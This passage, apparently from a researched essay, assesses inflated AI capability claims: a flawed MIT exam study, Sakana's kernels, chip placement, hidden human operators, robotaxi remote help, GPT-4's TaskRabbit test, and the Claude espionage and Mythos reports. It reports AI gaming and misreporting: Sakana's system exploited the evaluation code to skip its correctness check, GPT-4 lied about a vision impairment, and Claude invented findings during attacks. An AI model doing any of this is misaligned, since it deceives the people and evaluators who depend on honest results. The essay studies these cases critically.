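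The retries were another form of help. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023) reprints the code, which allowed up to 15 graded answers per question. About 16% of the questions were multiple choice. With four options, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The retries stopped when an answer was graded correct against the official solution, much as Clever Hans stopped tapping when von Osten moved his head.

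Not every fault helped GPT-4. The code swapped two inputs, so one prompt began with "You are" followed by the exam question, then gave an expert's name as the question to answer.

The students also started a rerun. With help from volunteer specialists, they marked 96 first-attempt answers by hand and found about 58% correct and 32% wrong, with the rest invalid or mostly correct. Even if all the remaining answers counted as correct, the total would be 68%, against the comparable 90% that GPT-4 scored on its own. The students hadn't finished checking their marks, but a gap this large suggests that GPT-4 had marked its own work generously.

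On 24 June, three MIT professors who co-wrote the paper said that their colleague Iddo Drori had posted it without many co-authors' consent and after hearing of problems that needed correcting. Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 can't get an MIT degree* (2023) quotes the last line of their statement: "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." This goes further than the evidence, because the students had shown only that the test was unsound, and nobody had yet given GPT-4 a sound one.

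### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that its kernels often ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard software library. It released more than 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could time them.

Independent attempts failed to confirm the speed-ups claimed for Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, and within days Sakana admitted that its test was faulty. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In some cases this let a kernel avoid the correctness check, so it could run extremely fast by skipping the calculation. Sakana missed this exploit even though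 it knew the system might cheat, having already discarded some early results because the system was reusing answers from a previous PyTorch run.

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) returned to the problem for Sakana that September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for such programs. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the flawed tasks. Some of these tasks had correct outputs so small that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. Others had outputs that hardly varied between tests, which made them easy to fake.

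Thirteen months after the announcement, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the kernels that Sakana had published for 59 problems. To check whether the kernels were legitimate, the reviewers used a language model to read the code. They accepted a kernel for 52 of the problems, with an average speed-up of 1.13 times. That average is based on Sakana's own timings, which the reviewers didn't repeat.

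The paper also estimates that the hardware could run these problems at most about 7.5 times as fast as PyTorch on average. Some problems have much more room for improvement than others, but anyone who had made this estimate in 2025 would have had reason to doubt frequent gains of 10 to 100 times before running any kernels. Smaller gains are real, since the paper's own system, using GPT-5.2, averaged a speedup of 2.79 times after the reviewers had removed suspicious kernels.

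### A browser built by agents

In January 2026 the coding company Cursor said that its AI agents had built a web browser from scratch in about a week, writing more than a million lines of code. Cursor published the code, and within days outside programmers reported that it wouldn't compile. They also found that the browser relied on libraries written by people, including parts of Servo, an existing browser engine. Cursor soon repaired the build. Simon Willison then compiled the browser and opened real web pages with it, though the pages displayed with visible faults.

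These attempts showed that the browser worked to some extent, and that "from scratch" was an exaggeration. They couldn't show whether the agents had worked alone, because running a program doesn't repeat the process of writing it. To test whether the agents could have worked alone, an outsider would have to start the same agents in an empty folder, with the same instructions and no further contact. This would take Cursor's harness and a large computing budget. One success would show that the agents didn't need help, though they might still have had some in the original run.

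### Google's chip-placement method

A dispute about chip design has lasted much longer. In June 2021 a Google team reported in Nature that it had trained an AI agent to arrange macros, the large blocks on a chip such as memory. The agent places them one at a time on a grid. Other software then positions clusters of standard cells, the chip's much smaller components, and calculates a cost from wire length, density and congestion. A lower cost gives the agent a higher reward. The team said its method took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on all key measures. It also reported better results than simulated annealing, an older method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that reduce the cost.

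Google released code for the method in January 2022, but not the designs of its AI chips (TPUs), which it had used for the main results. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, write that two essential parts of the code, for positioning the cells and for calculating the cost, came without readable source code. They worked out what these parts did and wrote their own versions. In February 2023 they reported that annealing and human experts did better than Google's method.

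#### The starting positions

One of their charges concerned possible hidden help from commercial design software, which gives the chip's components rough positions before the agent starts work. Google's process used these positions to even out the clusters of cells. The agent never saw the positions directly, but the clusters could still have carried uncredited information from the software about a good layout.

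Cheng and colleagues tested whether the method benefited from the commercial tool's positions by starting one design with every component in the lower-left corner. The results got worse, and they concluded that it had. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google that stacking everything on one spot had produced useless clusters. This is a good objection, because the test both removed useful information and supplied false information.

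Google's own test skipped the step that used the positions. Without them, the wiring on one block of a later TPU was 0.8% shorter, but the total delay beyond the chip's timing targets was about 5% greater. The other measures hardly changed. This test was better designed, and it suggests that the positions mattered little for that block. But Google tested only that block, which outsiders can't examine and which wasn't in the 2021 paper. Google had documented the step in its public code in June 2022, a year after the paper appeared.

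#### Pre-training and computing power

Google's main reply was that Cheng and colleagues hadn't run its method properly, and in particular had left out pre-training, in which the agent practises on other designs first. Goldie and colleagues compared this to testing the Go program AlphaGo before it had ever seen a game. They also complained that the rebuild used too little computing power, that training stopped too early, and that the test designs used outdated chip technology.

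Cheng and colleagues have since rerun the comparison with most of these objections in mind:

| | Google's 2021 paper | First rebuild | Updated rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks, for 48 hours | None | Google's released pre-trained model, and some of their own |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics chips for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 7 nm designs added |

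The researchers also doubled the amount of training that Google's code suggests, and allowed up to two more attempts when training failed on the largest designs. They kept eight GPUs because a later Google paper had recommended that setup. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better than Google's method, using far less computing power.

The objection about pre-training now looks fairly weak. Google wrote in its own notes in January 2022 that training from scratch on Ariane, a public processor design, gave results "comparable or better than" those in the paper. Goldie and colleagues point to a different result on Ariane, in which an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six. This shows that pre-training saves a lot of time, but the updated rebuild allowed extra time.

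Cheng and colleagues had also improved their annealing program, cutting its cost by up to 26%. This makes the comparison harder for Google but not unfair, since the main idea behind the improvement dates from 1994. A more important limitation is that they left out a newer option in Google's code, which combines the agent with another placement program, because they wanted to test the 2021 claim. Their results therefore don't show how good Google's current tool is.

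#### Where the dispute stands

Google's best evidence comes from its own use of the method. It says it has used these layouts in chips including three more generations of TPU, with 10 blocks in the first and 25 in the third. A company has little reason to put poor layouts into chips it depends on, so this is good evidence that the layouts were usable, but weaker evidence that they were better than the alternatives. Google also says that its method beat two leading commercial tools in a blind internal test in 2020, by 13 blocks to 4 and 15 to 1, with a few ties. The tools' licences forbid it from publishing the details.

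The critics have competing interests too. Andrew Kahng, the senior author of the rebuild, also led the work on RePlAce, an academic program that Google said it had outperformed. Igor Markov published a critical review in 2024 that relied on the rebuild and on an unpublished study from inside Google. Goldie and colleagues point out that he had co-written that study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. His review therefore adds little independent evidence. Nature investigated the complaints and let the paper stand, adding clarifications in September 2024.

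As of November 2025, Google had not released all the code and data, so nobody outside the company could repeat the main results. Cheng and colleagues have good evidence that Google's method performs worse than older ones on public designs, but outsiders have not tested the claim about Google's own chips. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the effectiveness of pre-training and the method's performance on very large designs still need confirmation. A joint trial could settle much of this. Google would set up its method, Cheng and colleagues would set up the annealing, and a third party would supply new designs and give both sides the same time and budget.

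### Missing help or a poor rebuild

When a rerun fails, the original may have had help that the rerun lacked, or the people doing the rerun may have set it up badly. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) shows how much the setup can matter. The evaluation group repeated KernelBench with a better harness and better prompts, and got much larger speed-ups than the original study. OpenAI's o3-mini-high made code run 1.81 times as fast. The project took about four weeks of an engineer's time, so critics who spent only an afternoon on a rerun could easily have missed the improvement.

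Anyone rerunning a system should start with a result that nobody disputes. Cheng and colleagues did this with the Ariane chip design and got a placement cost similar to the one Google had published with its code, so a basic mistake in their setup is unlikely, at least for that design.

A hypothetical example shows how much this check can matter. Suppose 90% of inflated claims fail to reproduce, but so do 40% of sound ones, because rebuilding a system is hard. If the initial probability of inflation is 20%, a failed reproduction raises it only to 36%. If only 5% of sound claims would still fail after the check is passed, the same failure raises the probability to 82%.

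The next step is to let the original developers repair the rerun in public, one change at a time. If a documented setting or a longer training run restores the result, the rerun was poorly set up. If the result comes back only when the prompt contains worked examples that give away the answers, as in the MIT paper, the original result depended on help. Computing power is harder to classify because it is legitimate if the developers disclosed it. The people doing the rerun can increase it in stages. If the results keep improving towards the original, a shortage of computing power probably explains part of the gap. If they level off well below it, adding more is unlikely to help.

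Outsiders can't reproduce a result if the developers keep a necessary part of the system secret. Developers with real trade secrets can let a neutral laboratory run the original system under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the scores and a list of the help the system received. If the developers refuse, outsiders have reason to doubt the claim but still don't know whether the system can do the task.

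## Evidence from insiders, journalists, regulators and courts

When a company won't let outsiders run its system, its staff may still know whether people are secretly doing the work. Journalists can persuade some of them to talk, and regulators and courts can force the company to hand over its messages and records. This evidence is especially useful for commercial services, because a customer sees only that the order went through.

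Legal documents differ in how much they establish. An indictment or complaint contains allegations not yet tested in court. A settlement ends a case by agreement, often without the company admitting anything. A verdict after a contested trial carries more weight because the defendant could challenge the evidence.

### The shopping app Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app was supposed to let people buy from any online shop with one tap, while AI chose the size, filled in the address and paid. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Saniger with securities and wire fraud, and the SEC (2025), the federal securities regulator, filed a civil complaint against him.

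In February 2020 a potential investor asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. He replied that success ranged "from 93% to 97%" if one looked at "the automation piece only" and assumed that Nate's users represented the entire world. The SEC alleges that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were then placing virtually every order by hand. It also quotes an employee's message to Saniger on 11 June 2021 saying that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate completed a funding round of about $34 million that month, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

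The alleged automation rate of zero applies to only part of Nate's history. From autumn 2021, bots completed a significant share of purchases. The SEC considers these bots much cruder than the AI Saniger had advertised, because each bot worked only on websites it had been trained on.

At least one investor tried the app before investing, and the purchase appeared to work. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors whose orders workers should complete promptly. Placing several hundred orders at once, under names unfamiliar to Nate, would have been a better test, because a fixed number of workers would fall behind while software could handle many orders in parallel.

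Most of Nate's employees couldn't have exposed the arrangement either. According to the Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. An ordinary employee's sincere denial would therefore have been very weak evidence.

If the SEC has quoted it fairly, the June 2021 message is strong evidence, because an employee wrote it privately before any investigation. But the SEC chose which line to quote, and the defence may dispute what "automation rate" meant. If it meant the share of purchases completed with no human involvement, it could have been zero even if software did part of the work on every order.

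Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls this the first case over a company's AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. The allegations were still untested when the criminal court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November.

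### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC's settled order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), describes how the system worked. From September 2022, Presto's own software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. This version needed a worker for every order, while a newer version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, needed one for about 70% of orders.

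Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors in five filings that its product eliminated "human order taking". The company also advertised a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but only interventions by the restaurant's own staff counted against that rate, so a restaurant could have scored 100% even if people abroad had entered every order.

Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (Perera, 2025) describes the settlement as non-monetary. The main charge required only negligence, so the order doesn't establish that Presto meant to deceive anyone. According to the law firm Nutter, until May 2026 the SEC would not settle a case involving a sanction unless the company promised not to deny the allegations publicly, so Presto's silence afterwards is not evidence that it agreed with the findings.

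Presto's filings are better evidence than the settlement. In late 2023, after learning of the investigation, the company disclosed that workers had to intervene in every order at most of the locations using its technology, and in over 70% of orders at the few locations testing the newer version. The disclosure is credible because it was embarrassing and a false filing would have added to Presto's legal trouble. The SEC also quotes an executive who objected in January 2023 that "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans".

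These figures don't cover Presto's largest customer, whose restaurants used technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto advertised completion rates of 95% to 99% for those restaurants, based on Hi Auto data it hadn't checked. The SEC found that Presto didn't know in detail how much human help Hi Auto's system needed, and its order includes no figure for this.

### Late and selective evidence

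A subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, can reveal how a company defined its numbers and who knew they were misleading. Outsiders could not have learned this from Presto's public statements. Until Presto's filing of November 2023, a stock analyst who followed the company thought "non-intervention" meant no human intervention.

But legal evidence usually arrives late. The news site The Information had reported in 2022 that Nate used human labour (Fortune, 2025). The charges came almost three years later, more than two years after Nate dissolved. The SEC published its Presto order a week after Presto (2025) announced the sale of its assets, when the findings were little use to anyone deciding whether to invest in the original company.

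Regulators tend to investigate after investors have lost money or someone has complained. If a company replaces its hidden operators with working software before anyone notices, there may never be a case. The known cases therefore can't show how common hidden operators are, or how often they are a temporary stage in building a real product.

Money affects which insiders come forward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects, but only when sanctions exceed $1 million. Presto paid nothing, so an employee who had reported it would have risked their job with no chance of an award. Awards and grudges also give informants a reason to exaggerate. An insider's account is most convincing when the person did the disputed work and has records from the time. Someone who entered Presto's orders would be a better witness than a colleague who had only heard about the work.

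Even a criminal conviction may not establish whether an AI product worked as claimed. Quinn Emanuel describes the case of Kubient, which sold AI software for detecting advertising fraud. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. But prosecutors described the crime as accounting fraud, so the conviction doesn't establish how well the software detected advertising fraud.

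### Google Duplex

In 2018, Google first demonstrated Duplex, which phones restaurants to book tables, without mentioning any human involvement. The company soon let reporters try it, and Fortune (2018) describes a call that Duplex passed to a human operator after a reporter asked about allergies and high chairs. The public therefore knew that Duplex had human backup, but not how much it was used.

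A year later a restaurant worker in California took a booking from a caller with an Irish accent, who laughed and denied being a robot. The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) reports that Google confirmed the caller was a person in a call centre. Google said that people began about 25% of Duplex calls and intervened in about 15% of the calls that software began. The share of calls involving a person was therefore

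0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 0.36.

Google reported that people started about 25% of Duplex calls and intervened in about 15% of those started by software, which means software handled about 64% of calls alone. The New York Times nevertheless concluded that Duplex was "still largely operated by humans". Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) leaves out that the 15% applies only to calls started by software, so a reader could easily add the two figures and conclude that people were involved in 40% of calls.

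In the newspaper's own test, people made three of the four successful bookings. If people begin a quarter of calls, as Google said, the chance of at least three in four being human is about 5%. That makes Google's figure look a little doubtful, but two of the three human calls were to the same restaurant, so they weren't independent. Google's figure also covered all calls, including those that didn't end in a booking.

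Google said it used human callers for Duplex when it wasn't sure that a restaurant took reservations, or when it suspected that the user was a spammer, so a human caller doesn't show that the software would have failed. The one booking that the software made alone went well, even when the manager asked whether there would be any children. To measure what Duplex could do, Google would have had to let the software attempt a random sample of the calls it normally gave to people.

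### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to let shoppers leave a store without going through a checkout. In May 2023 The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India had worked on it as of mid-2022. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, The Information also reported about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, compared with a target of 20 to 50.

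The story attracted little attention until April 2024, when Amazon began removing the system from its larger grocery stores and a much stronger version of the story spread. Pixel Envy's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion* quotes Gizmodo as saying that "the cashiers were simply moved off-site" and watched people as they shopped. Gizmodo also restated the review rate as 70% of sales needing review, which is equivalent only if no sale was reviewed more than once.

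In *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature*, Theo Wayt of The Information explains that the staff labelled images and videos to train the system and double-checked some transactions. The original report didn't describe them as remote cashiers, and Wayt calls the viral story an example of how online media can distort information. Amazon disputed the number of staff but acknowledged both kinds of work.

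Amazon also said the review rate was inaccurate, and told reporters that staff checked only a small minority of shopping visits, when the system had low confidence about a purchase. *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* quotes Amazon's denial that the system relies on reviewers "watching from afar". The evidence makes it fairly clear that people reviewed recordings, but not how often, because The Information relied on sources that readers can't examine and Amazon published no rate of its own.

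The disagreement may come partly from the dates, since the 700 reviews are from mid-2022 and Amazon replied almost two years later. The share of bills that reviewers changed would be a more useful figure. If they checked 70% of sales but corrected only 1%, the cameras rarely needed their help, whereas correcting half would mean the system depended heavily on people.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

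Insiders can also clear a company of using hidden operators. Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps built with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha. After the company collapsed in May 2025, a story spread on social media and in the press that Natasha was 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, initially believed the story that human developers at Builder.ai were impersonating its AI, Natasha. He then interviewed former Builder.ai engineers and reported in June 2025 that the story was false. A small team had built a real code generator using commercial language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Builder.ai did employ hundreds of developers, but their job was to build apps for customers.

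The former engineers had reputations to protect, but they were describing systems they had worked on. The viral version came largely from a social media post, and it was also implausible because a person can't write pages of code in the few seconds a language model takes.

An older report had made the story easier to believe. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal, citing documents and people familiar with the company, then called Engineer.ai, reported that human engineers did most of the programming the company credited to AI. That report may well have been accurate, but it doesn't show what the company was doing six years later. The collapse had more to do with finances. Bloomberg reported that Builder.ai had given creditors a 2024 sales estimate about four times the later figure. Misstated sales are a reason to trust the company less on other subjects, but they don't show that its software didn't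 work.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless-car companies openly employ remote staff, as do some makers of humanoid robots. To judge how independent a car is, the public needs to know how often people help and what counts as help. A company could truthfully say that humans sometimes help whether its staff advise a car once a week or steer it through every junction.

Cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, can send a question to a remote worker in confusing situations, such as when cones block a lane. The worker looks through the car's cameras and can answer the question, mark a lane as closed or suggest a path. The car's software still does the steering and braking, and can reject the suggestion. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that these workers guide the cars but do not drive them, and that some are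 in the Philippines.

Waymo later told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. If each assistant handles one car at a time, at most 2.3% of the fleet can be getting help at any moment, so people can't be secretly driving all the cars. But the assistants could still give brief help often. At 30 seconds per question, they could answer 8,400 questions an hour, or nearly three per car.

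Markey asked seven companies how often their cars needed remote help, and reported in March 2026 that none would give him a rate. Tesla told him that its staff could drive a car remotely at low speed as a last resort. Comparing Tesla's intervention counts with Waymo's could therefore be misleading, because a Tesla intervention may mean that a person drove the car, while a Waymo one may mean that a person answered a question.

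Even one company's figures can give quite different impressions of how much human help its cars needed. In 2023 the New York Times reported that staff at Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that Cruise had 1.5 workers per car. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The company said one remote assistant covered 15 to 20 cars.

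All of these figures could be accurate. The 1.5 workers included other operations staff, and frequent interventions can take little time if they are short. At 12 miles an hour, a car takes 20 minutes to cover four miles, and 3% of that is 36 seconds. Vogt also said that cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and sometimes resolved the problem before anyone responded.

Companies could make their figures comparable by reporting the number of requests for help per 1,000 miles, how long each lasted, and whether a person answered a question, chose a path or drove. They should also report what the car does when nobody answers, because this shows whether it needs people to prevent crashes or only to finish some trips after it has stopped safely.

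## Disputed claims about dangerous capabilities

A robotaxi is less impressive if it often needs human help, but an AI system that needs human help to do harm can still be very dangerous, because criminals can provide that help. Any human help counts against a claim that a system can do harm on its own. If the claim is instead that people can do more harm with the system than without it, help counts against the claim only when a real criminal couldn't have supplied it.

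### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. One passage, which quickly became famous, describes GPT-4 getting a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around CAPTCHA* (2023) lists the published steps. A TaskRabbit worker asked whether the customer was a robot. The model, "when prompted to reason out loud", wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the CAPTCHA answer. Cox's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* quotes OpenAI's description, which starts with the model messaging the worker and so leaves out how the model came to be on TaskRabbit.

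The evaluators gave a much fuller account in the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*. The center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, gave the model three kinds of help:

- The prompt told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250 on it.
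- ARC hadn't built a browsing tool yet, so a researcher did the clicking and typing that the model asked for and described each page to it. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was unclear.
- The worker opened the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. The model planned to pass it to "another instance of myself", which would have had the same difficulty. The researcher replaced this with a sentence saying that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

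The worker solved that CAPTCHA and asked about robots only after the site required another. ARC's record labels both the lie and the reasoning before it as text the model wrote. The second CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the worker's answer, possibly because involving people had slowed the process. The researcher ended the run there, so GPT-4 never logged in. The published steps stop at the worker's answer, so most readers probably assumed that the plan had worked.

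The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compared the two accounts in a 2023 essay, *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* She argued that the popular story credited GPT-4 with far more initiative than it had shown, since people had suggested the plan, operated the browser and given it a hint when it went wrong. That criticism is fair. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* goes further and says that a fair researcher would have stopped at the model's mistake and started another run.

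That would have been the right procedure for testing whether GPT-4 could act alone. But ARC says it let people help with fairly trivial obstacles to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models, and it dropped such hints from its later tests. Any criminal could also have told the model to ask the worker again. The hint therefore hardly affects the claim that a person could misuse GPT-4 in this way, but it badly weakens the claim that GPT-4 could do it unaided. OpenAI's system card didn't claim that GPT-4 could do it unaided, and reported that early tests had found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources.

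By the evaluators' own account, GPT-4 had help with the task. If that account is accurate, it had no help with the lie, although a prompt containing a fake name had already given it something to hide. ARC withheld the exact wording of its prompts and didn't say how many runs it made, so nobody can estimate how often GPT-4 would have lied.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) makes a much larger claim about autonomy. In mid-September 2025 the company detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a handful.

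Anthropic credits Claude with 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The percentage depends on how work is measured, and the report doesn't define a unit. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was between about 1% and 14%. The human share of control was much larger, because the operation could not proceed to its most serious steps until someone approved them.

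None of these figures seems to include building the harness that ran Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it the hardest part of the system and "human intensive" in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The shorter summary is therefore misleading when it says AI performed 80% to 90% "of the campaign". The full report gives that figure for tactical work.

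Anthropic's main evidence of autonomy is the speed of the group's activity, which at its peak included thousands of requests, often several per second. (The summary originally said "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected a day later.) As with the busiest accounts on Moltbook, this speed shows that software was acting, but not who directed it. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude. If the hackers did other work on their own computers, Anthropic could not include it in the total.

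Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic", but would have taken about ten people without AI.

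Critics complained that outsiders could check very little of this. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and said the techniques were all standard. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partners.

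Publishing the indicators would have helped confirm the break-ins, but not how much of the work Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for more relevant evidence on how often people had intervened, where the model had failed, and which tasks ordinary software could have done as well. Anthropic could provide much of this from its logs of prompts and replies, perhaps by letting an outside examiner read them in confidence.

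Anthropic's motives are also inconclusive. A company gains little by inventing a story about spies misusing its product, so the misuse itself is quite credible. But the report also advises security teams to adopt AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. That advice is more persuasive if AI largely ran the attack than if skilled people ran it with AI as a fast assistant.

Later publications by Anthropic support parts of the critics' case. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared the group with other malicious users among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used 30 recognised hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues conclude that the harness it had built set the group apart. The score also covers the attacker's profile and the damage done, so a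 score of 100 does not measure how much Claude contributed.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) said that the same way of operating had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The report includes indicators of compromise for one group, which it links to Russian espionage, and notes that Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July. This gives outsiders better evidence that that group's operation happened, but Anthropic is still the only source for how much of it the AI did.

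Human help in the 2025 campaign is ruled in, and Anthropic disclosed it from the start. Its true share remains unknown.

### Claude Mythos and software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These are different abilities, since an attacker has to notice a flaw and then build something that takes advantage of it.

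*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The paper also reported thousands of other serious flaws.

Their search worked as follows:

1. Claude ranked the files in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain a flaw.
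2. Many copies of Mythos each examined a different file, starting with the most promising. The prompt essentially asked them to find a security flaw, and they had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the answer.
3. Each copy tested its suspicions by running the program, and wrote a report with a demonstration if it found anything.
4. Another copy of Mythos discarded reports that were wrong or unimportant.
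5. Human specialists checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

Carlini and colleagues say that the model made almost all the discoveries without human help after the first prompt. They argue that a previously unknown flaw can't have come from the training data, so finding one must be "genuine". This is a good argument against contamination, but it doesn't address steering, since an expert could also lead the model to an unknown flaw by pointing it at a suspicious function.

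They disclosed that the run that found the old OpenBSD bug was one of about a thousand. That run cost less than $50, but the whole search cost just under $20,000, and they pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings.

Anthropic's evidence about exploitation is impressive but narrower than it first seems. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times, or in about 72% of its attempts. But the test left out some of Firefox's defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

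#### What outsiders could check

By April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos had found. Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe the rest, so it published hashes of some of its reports and promised to reveal the contents within 135 days of telling the maintainers about the flaws. The hashes can't show how Anthropic obtained the reports.

The patched flaws are real no matter who found them, but the thousands of others are less certain. Human reviewers had examined 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model for 89% of them. Anthropic sends its most serious findings to reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

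The best evidence about autonomy comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

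AISI gave the model its goal and access to the network, but had no reason to rescue a failing run. Its tests therefore practically rule out secret steering by Anthropic's staff as an explanation for these results. They don't show that Mythos could attack a well-protected organisation, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

AISI later tested the newer version that Anthropic had given its partners. It completed the attack in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. A real improvement is more likely because the newer version also completed AISI's second simulation in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

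Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI also found that some sceptics who had said Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had often used results from the older version, or from benchmarks on which both models were near the maximum score.

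The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use its models, so people were searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

Epoch AI also cites curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, where Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier AI tools. But those tools had already searched the code, and strong and weak tools will get similar results when there are few flaws left to find.

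### Why being shown where to look is help

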